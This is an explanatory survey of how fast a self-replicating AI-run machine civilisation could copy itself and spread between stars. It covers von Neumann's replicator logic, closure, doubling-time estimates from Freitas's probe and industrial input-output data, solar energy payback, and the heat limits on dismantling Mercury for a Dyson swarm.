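# Self-replicating AI expansion through star systems: how fast and how far a machine civilisation could grow

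## What the subject is and which quantities an estimate needs

A self-replicating machine civilisation would be a population of AI-run machines that builds copies of itself from the rock, metal and sunlight around a star. It would turn the star system into power stations and computers, then send copies to other stars to repeat the process. Nobody has built such a machine, but physicists and engineers have been calculating for decades how quickly such a civilisation could spread. Some want to know how large a civilisation could become in the distant future. Others argue that an older civilisation elsewhere should have filled the galaxy by now, an idea known as the Hart-Tipler argument. For both purposes, an estimate needs the few quantities that determine how fast the population grows and what finally stops it.

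### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann set out a theory of self-replicating machines in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, before spaceflight. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, starts from a puzzle. A machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes, so machines that make other machines should get simpler with each generation, yet living things reproduce without getting simpler.

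His solution uses a written description and three units. Unit A builds whatever a description specifies, unit B duplicates descriptions, and unit C controls the other two. C first has B make two copies of the description, then has A build the machine, which uses up one copy. Finally, C attaches the second copy to the new machine and releases both. If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the result is a second complete machine with its own instructions. If the description also includes another device D, every copy comes with a D. This is the useful part for expansion through space, since D can be a solar collector, a computer or a spacecraft.

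Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of ready-made parts, such as girders and switches, and put off the question of fuel and energy. A machine on an asteroid would have to start from ore. Engineers therefore ask about closure, the share of a replicating system's parts that it can make without imports.

Two short papers published six days apart in 1960 supplied the rest. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, suggested that an advanced society might send modest probes to about a thousand suitable stars. Each probe would run on starlight and carry a radio transmitter and a computer able to converse with whoever lived there. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, argued that an industrial species would surround its star within a few thousand years and use all its light. Writers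 now usually picture this as a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the star.

Bracewell's probes did not copy themselves. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Arbib was the first to suggest self-copying probes in the scientific literature, in 1974, and he already linked the idea to artificial intelligence. Freitas then sketched a design in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980). The case for copying rests mostly on scale. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) favours self-copying probes for searches that cover more than 1,000 stars and extend beyond 100 light-years, which were the limits of Bracewell's plan. Such craft are now called von Neumann probes, although von Neumann's 1949 lectures were about the logic of copying, not travel.

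Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, pointed out that the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Michael Hart's human colonists with machines because people are fragile and costly to support. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, explains that a colony needs life support, medicine, government and heavy shielding, while a machine can lie dormant for millennia, and its makers can tolerate losing most of the ones they launch. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that uneven habitability, which leaves gaps in models of biological settlement, plausibly matters much less for machines.

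The definition does not require AI. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) observe in *Eternity in six hours* that a ship full of human couples with a factory on board would count as a von Neumann probe, though an impractical one weighing thousands of tons. AI lets a probe make judgements without a crew. A probe at a star five light-years away would wait ten years for home to answer a question, so nobody can steer the work remotely. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a category of probe that Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter call the "Philosopher", which decides on arrival what to build and designs it there.

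### The quantities

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish between the replicator and the probe, which many discussions treat as the same thing. The replicator is the machine, including its AI, that can build a working copy of itself from local material and energy. The probe is everything that leaves the launcher, including the replicator, engine, fuel and shielding. The replicator's mass affects how fast it copies itself, and the probe's mass affects how much energy the launch takes.

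The first quantity is copying speed, usually measured as the doubling time, the time in which a stock of machines or power doubles. The conversion time is longer. It runs from a replicator's arrival in a star system until that system can launch its own probes, so it includes all the doublings plus the building of collectors and launchers. An estimate that uses a factory's doubling time instead of the conversion time will greatly overstate the speed of expansion.

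Usable power is what remains of the star's output after losses. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight ends up as useful work. An estimate also needs probe speed and the distance between stars, which together give the travel time, and fan-out, the number of targets to which one converted system sends probes directly. Fan-out can range from one or two to an enormous number. Armstrong and Sandberg have a single system launch probes at every galaxy within reach, reasoning that the main drawback of a longer trip is the extra time, and they need only two or three generations of replicators to get to every reachable star. The frontier is the moving outer edge of the settled region.

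How many of these quantities an estimate needs depends on its scale. Kipping's model of the whole universe has three parameters: how often a galaxy produces an expanding population, how fast the front moves, and when the first expansion may start. It leaves out conversion time, which is reasonable over billions of years but would be a serious omission in a model of expansion between neighbouring stars.

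### Light-years, parsecs and the Kardashev scale

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Dividing a distance in light-years by a speed expressed as a fraction of the speed of light (written c) gives the travel time in years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1c as an illustrative speed, at which crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years takes a million years. Astronomers more often write in parsecs. One parsec is 3.26 light-years, the distance at which the gap between Earth and the Sun spans an angle of one arcsecond. A cubic parsec holds about 35 cubic light-years, so confusing the two units in a star density makes the star count wrong by a factor of 35.

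The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by the power they use. Type I commands the energy resources of a planet, Type II those of a star, and Type III those of a galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives a formula that fills in the gaps:

K = (log₁₀ W) / 10 − 0.6

where W is power in watts. Type I is then 10¹⁶ watts, Type II 10²⁶ and Type III 10³⁶. Humanity, at about 20 × 10¹² watts, comes out at 0.73. That looks like three quarters of the way to Type I, but the scale is logarithmic and the real fraction is one five-hundredth.

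The scale also doesn't measure how far a population has spread. Ivliev expects expansion to be quiet, with perhaps a million to a billion small outposts. A billion outposts drawing a megawatt each would use 10¹⁵ watts in total, so a population spread over much of the galaxy would still fall short of Type I.

### What exploratory engineering can and cannot show

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from exploratory engineering, which identifies techniques that are compatible with known physics and could plausibly become feasible one day, without predicting that anyone will develop them. Armstrong and Sandberg, who take the method from the engineer Eric Drexler, make two assumptions. The first is that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control. Bacteria copy themselves and brains think, so this assumption allows for both self-replicating machines and AI.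 The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, so the size of a project is no longer an obstacle.

The method works best for setting limits. For example, no swarm of any design can collect more light than its star gives off. The method is much less reliable for predicting dates. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that checking a device against physics is easy, but judging whether, how and when anyone could build it is far subtler. Ivliev's survey of company plans from 2026 illustrates this gap. It includes a SpaceX satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing on board and a long-range vision of making solar cells and radiators on the Moon. Ivliev treats these as commercial ambitions, not proven engineering, and an orbital data centre is still far from being a factory that copies itself.

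The method does not cover motives. For most of their paper, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humanity badly wants to colonise the universe, and they argue separately that somebody probably would. Dyson likewise offered his scheme as something that may have happened elsewhere, not as a prediction for the solar system. Ivliev and the astrophysicist Sergey Popov could accept every figure in the same engineering study and still disagree about whether a rational AI would have reason to expand. Ivliev, replying to Popov, holds that expansion becomes rational once industry in space can run itself, as insurance and as a way of preserving knowledge. Popov thinks a rational AI might see little point in it if prestige and romance were the main reasons for going.

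### The reference case

Worked examples are easier to compare if they share their inputs. The reference case is this set:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power output of the star | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | Measured value for the Sun |
| Conversion time | 50 years | Engineering guess |
| Distance between neighbouring targets | 5 light-years | Rounded from the star density |
| Star density | 0.004 per cubic light-year | Rough count near the Sun |
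| Probe speed | 0.5c | Engineering guess |

These values are illustrations, not predictions, but the density is consistent with a rough check. A sphere 100 light-years in radius has a volume of 4.2 million cubic light-years, so it should hold about 17,000 stars. Ivliev estimates that it contains around 10,000 target systems. Bracewell counted 1,000 "likely" stars there and took them to be 5 per cent of the total, which implies 20,000 stars, though he considered his curve accurate only to within a factor of ten. The spacing also fits this density, at which randomly scattered stars would have their nearest neighbour 3.5 light-years away on average and stars on a regular grid would be 6.3 light-years apart.

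Most stars near the Sun are red dwarfs, which are much dimmer than the Sun, so multiplying the number of stars by the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts greatly overstates the power of a settled region.

The two engineering guesses, probe speed and conversion time, are the least certain quantities. In the reference case, each step outward takes 60 years, 10 for flight and 50 for conversion. Doubling the probe speed to very nearly c would save five years. Increasing the conversion time to 1,000 years, roughly the generation time of Freitas's design, would make each step 17 times longer. At 0.01c, the lower of the two speeds Ivliev considers, the flight alone would take 500 years, ten times as long as conversion in the reference case.

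### Exponential and cubic growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a starting number N₀ and a doubling time T, the number after time t is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Growth is cubic when the quantity rises with the cube of the time. A frontier that moves outward at a steady speed v encloses a sphere of radius vt, and if that sphere contains n stars per unit of volume, the number inside is

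N = n × (4/3)π(vt)³

Kipping's model uses the same formula for the volume a front has swept, with a correction for the expansion of the universe.

The table compares the two in the reference case. In the third column, each system founds one new system every 60-year step. The fourth column gives the number of stars within the farthest distance the frontier can have reached from the starting point, which grows by 5 light-years per step.

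| Steps | Years | Systems, if the number doubles each step | Stars inside the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 300 | 32 | 260 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,024 | 2,100 |
| 12 | 720 | 4,096 | 3,600 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1 million | 17,000 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 1.1 trillion | 134,000 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 million |

The population can never exceed the smaller of the two numbers. For the first 11 steps, the smaller number is in the doubling column, and a higher fan-out would speed up growth. From the twelfth step onward, the number of stars within reach is smaller. Systems deep inside the settled region have no empty neighbours left, so only those near the frontier can still send probes to new stars. Cubic growth never stops by itself, but its relative rate keeps falling. After 6,000 years, the next doubling takes another 1,560 years.

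Continuing the doubling past that point is probably the most tempting mistake in the subject. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, which is 38 doublings from a single star. At 60 years per doubling, the machines would reach every star in 2,280 years, but even light travels only 2,280 light-years in that time, a small fraction of the galaxy's width.

Inside a single star system, by contrast, doubling describes growth fairly well while metal and sunlight last, because everything is close together and each new machine can start work immediately. Humanity's present power use would have to double about 44 times to match the full output of the Sun. That would take about 3,000 years at the growth rate Dyson used, 1 per cent a year, or 44 years with a doubling time of one year.

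## Estimating how fast machines can copy themselves

The doubling time of a set of machines depends on how quickly it can make its own mass in new machines and how much of that mass must come from elsewhere. Engineers who design replicators have mostly based their estimates on parts lists and ore. A newer approach is to calculate how fast existing industry could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. The resulting estimates range from about ten days to 52 years.

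### Closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results. The group counted a system as closed only if it could supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques its operations need. The definition has to be this strict because copying is easy if someone else does most of the work, as in the group's example of a robot that only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot.

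Suppose a factory can make a share c of its own mass, and ships deliver I tons a year of the parts it can't make. Each ton of new machinery uses up 1 − c tons of imports, so the factory can never add more than

I / (1 − c) tons a year

no matter how large it has become. Growth is exponential until the factory reaches this limit and linear afterwards. The table follows a 100-ton factory, the size of NASA's, on the assumptions that it would double every year if parts were unlimited and that it receives 50 tons of them a year.

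| Closure | Most it can add per year | Doubling stops after | Mass after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 tons | 3.9 years | 18,000 tons |
| 99% | 5,000 tons | 6.2 years | 76,000 tons |
| 99.9% | 50,000 tons | 9.5 years | 600,000 tons |
| 100% | no limit | never | 105 million tons |

Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent makes the factory 34 times larger after 20 years, and going from 99.9 to 100 per cent makes it a further 175 times larger.

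The parts a factory can't make for itself are usually light and very hard to make. Bearings need hard surfaces ground to tight tolerances, and chips need extremely pure materials and a long chain of specialised plants. A factory can therefore make 99 per cent of its own parts by mass and still lack most of the industry it needs to copy itself.

A replicator at another star gets no deliveries. If it brings a stock S of parts it can't make, it can build a total of S / (1 − c), where c is its closure, the fraction of each machine's mass it can make itself. With ten tons of chips and 99.9 per cent closure, it can build 10,000 tons of machinery. If the same ten tons had to be enough to turn a planet the size of Mercury into machines, chips could make up no more than 3 parts in 10²⁰ of each machine's mass, so interstellar expansion requires complete closure.

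A replicator doesn't have to be complete on arrival, however. Some engineers propose partial self-replication, in which a probe makes its simple, heavy parts on site, uses a stock of imported parts for the rest, and adds the missing industries as it grows. The NASA group planned something similar for the Moon, with repeated rounds of finding a gap, filling it and checking the enlarged system. People on Earth could also reprogram and redesign the lunar factory by remote control, which wouldn't be possible with an interstellar replicator.

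### Freitas's probe and the price of lead

Freitas made the most detailed early calculation in 1980, for an interstellar probe. Freitas and Merkle call it the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating probe, and note that it ignored nanotechnology.

In this design, a 443-ton package called the seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years growing into a 346,000-ton factory. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe, which weighs 10.7 million tons with its fuel. Making a copy therefore takes 1,000 years after landing, so it would be wrong to describe the design as a 500-ton machine that copies itself in 500 years. Growth is exponential only in the first 500 years, when the seed's mass rises 781-fold, or 9.6 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 52 years. After that it is linear, because the factory builds the probe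 instead of expanding itself.

Freitas chose the 500 years as an input, but his figures for refining ore lead to almost the same growth rate. Refineries make up 17 per cent of the factory's mass. Each kilogram of refinery processes 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ kilograms of ore a second, which is ten times better than an existing design for a lunar aluminium plant. And each kilogram of new factory takes about 27,000 kilograms of ore. So the growth rate is

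0.17 × 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ / 27,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second

or 1.3 per cent a year.

The result is so slow because of the 27,000 figure. Aluminium is common, so the lunar aluminium plant could produce its own weight in the metal in 32 days, even without the tenfold improvement. But Freitas had no parts list for his factory, so he based its chemical make-up on what the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976. That mixture is 0.34 per cent lead, and he assumed the moon's rock contains only 0.15 parts of lead per million. Obtaining the lead therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the ore needed. Americans in the 1970s used most of their lead in car batteries and petrol, neither of which a factory on an airless moon would need. If refining is the bottleneck, leaving out the lead would cut the doubling time from 52 years to about eight.

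The starship has the same problem with different metals. Aluminium makes up about two thirds of its unfuelled mass and requires 2 kilograms of ore a second over the 500 years. Molybdenum makes up only about a ninth but requires 2,540 kilograms a second. Freitas considered making the scarce elements in fusion reactors, but the reactors would have weighed nearly seven times as much as the factory.

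Designers can avoid much of this by choosing parts that can be made from the local rock. In October 2025, Ellery argued that the Moon is an ideal manufacturing base and that a replicator could build nuclear reactors there from lunar material. His model is the Magnox reactor, an early British type that runs on natural uranium, so the replicator would not need an enrichment plant. He also thinks solar cells dominate in spacecraft because of a historical accident. Mirrors could instead concentrate sunlight on a thermionic converter, which produces current by driving electrons off a hot surface. Simpler machines may be heavier or less efficient, but for a replicator, being able to make all its parts matters more.

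### Growth rates from economic data

An industrial economy already makes nearly everything it consists of, except its workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates that if AI-controlled robots replaced those workers, the machines could copy themselves in about a year with today's physical technology.

One of its calculations compares the value of what factories produce with what the factories cost. In 2022 US manufacturing produced $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. AI management might speed this up by a factor of two to four. Another calculation starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and matches the best workers, so it does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year each. It would pay for itself in five months.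 But the robot's price assumes that the factories already exist. A robot population that doubles every few months would have to build new factories very quickly, which costs far more. Including that cost brings the estimate back to a year or two, not counting any savings from cheap AI planning. These figures are rough, and one line of the appendix gives "a few years" instead.

The doubling time is also shorter than the payback time if every new machine starts work immediately. For example, if machines produce their own value in two years, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or 1.4 years.

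Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also arrives at roughly annual doubling, with much better data. He is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and the calculations are in his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. They use US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from all the others. Von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The condition is

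x = (A + D + gB) x

where x is the list of every industry's output. A gives the materials that each unit of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out and needs replacing, and B the equipment that has to exist in the first place. The growth rate g is the one at which the economy produces exactly what it needs to expand, with nothing left over.

With free labour and factories running around the clock apart from maintenance, g is 0.85 a year. Paying for the robots and computers lowers it to 0.79. More expensive mining and a replacement for fossil fuels lower it further to 0.70, and delays in building and installing equipment lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If the machines never stopped, the doubling time would be nine months. Diverting part of the output to human consumption raises the doubling time to about 2.2 years, or about 1.2 years if the machines never stop.

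In the tables of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so the economy would take 18 months to double instead of ten and a half. Binder's essay describes the result as insensitive to such an increase, but the tables support only the weaker claim that it wouldn't turn years into decades. It would still change predicted dates substantially.

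These numbers are harder to apply to another star system. An asteroid has no oil or gas, so the all-electric case applies, and solar power with batteries gives a growth rate of 0.45 a year, or one doubling every 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. The ore would also be poorer. A copper mine on Earth processes about 200 tons of rock for each ton of metal, while the rock in Freitas's design would require 10,000. Most importantly, the tables describe an entire national economy, which comes close to closure because it is so large. A seed of a few hundred tons would have to contain the essentials of 398 industries. Annual doubling is therefore a reasonable estimate for a replicator that has grown into a full industrial base, but probably too optimistic for its first years.

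### Faster methods and the cost of waiting

There is also reason to expect faster growth than the tables give, because their production methods suit expensive human workers and slow growth. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth without offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. It also assumes cheaper, less durable equipment, since an economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years. Finally, it assumes a return to production methods from as early as 1947, which needed more workers but less machinery. Together these changes give a doubling time of four to eight months without any new technology.

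Below that, delays become the main obstacle. If a new machine starts work only after a lag L, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r e^(−gL)

where r is the rate without any lag. Take a lag of six months. An economy that would otherwise double every 12 months now takes about 16. One that would otherwise double every month takes 3.4 months, more than three times as long. An estimate that makes the machines more productive but ignores how long they take to build and install will go wrong mainly at the fast end.

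Smaller equipment would shorten the delays. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that most industrial processes run N times faster when the equipment is N times smaller, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. He chose a machine shop at one fifth of normal size and estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The miniature economy could later build full-sized equipment.

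Forethought uses biology to estimate the upper limit on replication speed. Bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable limit for machines. These examples show that matter can organise itself that fast, but not that machines that have to smelt metal and etch chips could do the same. Rats also have the advantage of eating food that other organisms have already made.

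Learning curves are a less reliable guide. In many industries, the cost halves with every few doublings of cumulative production. Davidson and Hadshar use such data to predict that the robot population will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If they extend the most favourable curve until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth, the doubling time falls below one second. No factory can work at that speed, so some physical limit must slow growth long before that point.

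### Do solar panels grow too slowly?

Energy could set that limit. A replicator that runs on sunlight has to make its new panels with energy from the old ones, and today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used in making them. If this energy payback time is T years, the power supply can't grow faster than 1/T per year, even with unlimited labour and materials. If T is one year, doubling takes at least about eight months. Binder's input-output tables give a payback time of 1.6 years for solar electricity, which raises the minimum to 13 months, so monthly doubling is impossible on these figures.

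The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the one-year figure reflects how panels are designed rather than a physical limit. Most of a panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. If the power supply doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help make its successors. Binder proposes instead a thin film that rolls out over the ground and lasts one year. Making it takes 0.102 megajoules per watt of average output. A watt is one joule per second, so the film generates the energy used to make it in 102,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

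Adding batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line lengthens the energy payback time to 10.4 days. The factories that make the panels, cables and batteries also take energy and time to build, and including them gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Across several versions of the system, and with delays of up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain, the minimum stays between about ten days and a month.

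Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to make a material from its ore. The best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice that minimum, so most of the gain has to come from using less material, as the thin film does. If every process reached its thermodynamic limit, the payback time for the 1,000-kilometre system would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

This answers the objection as far as physics is concerned, but nobody has built the system. It relies on perovskite tandem cells, which are layered solar cells not yet manufactured at scale. Binder also thinks that robots and chips might limit growth more than energy does. In orbit around a star, collectors would have no night and so wouldn't need batteries for it. But the film is mostly plastic, which requires carbon, and carbon is scarce on the Moon.

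### From a factory to a planet

Small differences in doubling time add up over a large expansion. Take a stock of machines with a mass of 10⁹ kilograms, about three times Freitas's factory, and let it grow until it equals the mass of Mercury, the planet that Armstrong and Sandberg would take apart for building material. The number of doublings is

log₂(3.3 × 10²³ / 10⁹) ≈ 48

At one month per doubling this takes four years, and at one year per doubling it takes 48.

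| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time for 48 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas's seed | 52 years | 2,500 years |
| Input-output tables, today's methods | 9 months to 1.2 years | 36 to 58 years |
| Input-output tables, best past and present methods | 4 to 8 months | 16 to 32 years |
| Energy limit with thin solar film | 10 days to 1 month | 1.3 to 4 years |

The starting mass matters much less. Freitas's 443-ton seed is over 2,000 times smaller than a seed of 10⁹ kilograms, but starting with it adds only 11 doublings, for a total of 59. To fit them into the reference case's 50-year conversion time, the doubling time would have to average ten months or less, assuming that the system needs machines totalling Mercury's mass before it can launch probes.

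The doubling time would probably also change. Suppose that machines improve as they multiply, so that the doubling time starts at one year, halves after every three doublings and can't fall below one month. The first 12 doublings then take 5.6 years and the other 36 take three years, for a total of 8.6. More than half of the time goes into the first quarter of the doublings, when the stock is still a tiny fraction of its final size. A slow start of ten or twenty years, while a seed has trouble making its first chips, could easily last longer than all the growth that follows.

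All these times hold only if material and energy arrive as fast as the machines can use them. That becomes doubtful near the end, because the machines have to move half of the planet's mass during the last doubling.

### Machines in 2026

There is no self-copying machine to time, so the closest available measure is how long it takes the number of robots built by people in ordinary factories to double. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by May 2025.

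The control problem is shrinking quickly. In 2025 Ellery doubted that large language models could form the basis of a mind for the physical world, because they don't learn by sensing and acting. By August 2026, according to Binder, such models were running robot arms, flying drones and programming robot dogs, and related training methods had produced robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Hardware is also getting cheaper. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming at $20,000 for a full-sized one. These prices support the assumption of cheap robot labour in the economic estimates. Little can be inferred from them about closure, since the robots come from the same worldwide supply chain as cars and phones.

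The SpaceX satellite in Ivliev's survey would show that large computers can get power and lose heat in orbit, but every part of it would still come from Earth, so its closure is zero. The company's hopes for manufacturing on the Moon are more relevant, because solar cells and radiators are heavy parts that a lunar factory could plausibly make early. If the chips still came from Earth, the factory would grow only as fast as deliveries allowed. Claims about self-replicating spacecraft, from SpaceX or anyone else, would become useful for an estimate once they included a list of the parts made from local rock and a measured time for one complete copy.

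## Taking a star system apart and collecting its energy

A replicator that has grown into a full industry still needs enough material for a Dyson swarm and enough power to move that material. Estimates of this stage usually start from Armstrong and Sandberg's model, in which machines take Mercury apart in 31 years. The growth in the model is plausible, but the model leaves out the heat the work would release on the planet. That heat could stretch the schedule from decades to millennia. Lighter collectors, or material from asteroids, would bring it back to decades.

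### The Mercury model

The swarm orbits at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where a complete sphere would have an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect most of the area to be mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines. The mirrors would be perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiffer struts.

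The work begins with 1 square kilometre of solar panels on the planet. A third of the collected sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. The rest of the power goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing material, or is lost. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and making the collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years. On these assumptions, the planet is taken apart completely after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

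The result is easy to check by hand. Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre receives 9 billion watts, of which 3 billion are useful and 0.3 billion lift material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the machines launch 33 kilograms a second. Half of that is usable, which makes 4.3 square metres of new collector a second, or 670 square kilometres in five years. The finished swarm is 4.2 × 10¹⁶ times larger than the first square kilometre, and

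670^5.9 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁶

so the job takes about six cycles of five years.

The collectors multiply several hundredfold per five-year cycle at first. Growth then settles into a steady rate g, given by the lag formula g = r e^(−gL). Here r is 134 a year, because each collector collects enough energy annually to build 134 times its own area, and L is the five-year lag. The growth rate is therefore 0.98 a year, and the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. A common mistake is to treat the five years as the doubling time, which would mean the 55 doublings the swarm needs take 276 years.

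The count of six cycles is slightly optimistic because it assumes everything launched during a cycle starts work when the cycle ends. If every load takes the full five years to start work, emptying the planet takes about 35 years. With a one-year lag, it takes about 10 years, more than the 7 it would take if the total shrank in proportion to the lag.

About 98 per cent of the mass leaves in the last four years, so even a short head start could matter a lot in a race to build a swarm.

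The model tracks power and mass but leaves out the machinery. The first square kilometre of panels already supports a mine that launches a million tons a year, and the mines, launchers and factories must then also double every eight and a half months. That rate is within the range that industrial data suggest for a complete economy, but nobody has designed the equipment. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult a Dyson sphere would be to build. It proposes fixing the number and ability of the AI workers, then estimating how long they would need. The only public example Epoch could think of was Binder's work on solar power.

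### The heat objection

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, the planet's binding energy, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. The difficulty is heat rather than energy supply, because power used on the planet also warms it.

In the version with a full five-year lag, less than 1 per cent of the swarm is working when the last of Mercury's rock is launched, but it already sends the planet about 9 × 10²³ watts. If the nine tenths of this power not used for lifting became heat at the surface, the surface would have to reach about 21,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg were concerned about cooling the planet's hot core, but the beamed power is a far larger source of heat.

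*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* works through this objection using the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives the most heat a surface can radiate:

P = σAT⁴

Here A is the area, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Mercury's ground melts at around 2,000 kelvin, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, among the most heat-resistant materials known, melts at about 4,000. According to the essay, heat would stop the exponential growth after about two decades, and the rest of the work would take decades to millennia longer.

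How long it takes to dismantle Mercury depends mostly on the launcher's efficiency. At 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), the planet's surface can radiate 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If a share e of the power used on the planet goes into lifting material and the rest becomes heat there, the lifting power can't exceed e / (1 − e) times that figure. Dividing Mercury's gravitational binding energy by this maximum lifting power gives the shortest possible time.

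| Share of power that lifts material | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 2,000 K |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 121,000 years | 7,600 years |
| 50% | 13,000 years | 840 years |
| 90% | 1,500 years | 93 years |
| 99% | 140 years | 8.5 years |

These times are for a planet that keeps its full surface area. The planet shrinks as the machines remove material, which leaves less area to radiate heat from and makes each time two thirds longer.

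The model's figure of 10 per cent is the worst case, but most of the other 90 per cent is for processing, which doesn't have to happen on Mercury. If the machines launch raw rock into space and refine it there, only losses in the launcher and the power receiver heat the planet. Electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory approach 100 per cent efficiency, though Armstrong and Sandberg assume only 50 per cent for launching probes. Superconductors also have to stay very cold, which is difficult on a planet at 1,000 kelvin.

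The launched rock could carry away some of the heat. A launcher that is 95 per cent efficient wastes about 0.47 million joules per kilogram launched, enough to warm that kilogram of rock by 950 degrees. If the machines could transfer this waste heat to the rock just before launch, the rock would cool off in space and the planet's surface would hardly need to radiate any of it. Storing the heat in the planet doesn't work, because rock conducts heat so poorly that it travels only about 25 metres down in ten years.

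Radiators would need a large area but little of the swarm's material. To lift all of Mercury in four years with a 90 per cent efficient launcher, the machines would need radiators at 1,000 kelvin with 370 times the planet's surface area. That is less than a millionth of the swarm's area. Getting the heat up to the radiators would be the hard part, because a structure that large would collapse under Mercury's gravity without support. The essay suggests orbital rings, which are platforms that hover over a fast-moving band of material circling the planet.

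It also considers using the heat to vaporise the planet so that its atoms escape. At 97,000 kelvin, the temperature Mercury would reach if it received the Sun's entire output, iron atoms would move at 6,000 metres a second on average, faster than the planet's escape speed of 4,300. The essay suggests aiming sunlight at the planet with mirrors, but focused sunlight can't heat anything beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin, at which iron atoms average only about 1,500 metres a second. A swarm that converts sunlight into electricity and beams the power to the planet would avoid this limit, but it would still have to catch the escaping vapour.

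### Using less material

The simplest remedy is to make lighter collectors. If they weigh 28 grams per square metre, the same as iron foil less than four thousandths of a millimetre thick, a full swarm needs only 0.7 per cent of Mercury. At 1,000 kelvin and with a 90 per cent efficient launcher, launching that much takes 18 years instead of 1,500.

Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits, which limits how light a collector can be. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) gives a formula for the ratio between this push and the Sun's gravity. The two forces are equal at about 0.77 grams per square metre. A collector of that weight would hover without orbiting, and a lighter one would blow away unless something held it down. A full swarm of hovering collectors at Mercury's distance would weigh 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, about 1 per cent of the asteroid belt. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) gives the mass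 of Dyson's original design as about one Jupiter, some 60 million times more. An estimate of how many planets the builders need should therefore state the collectors' weight per square metre.

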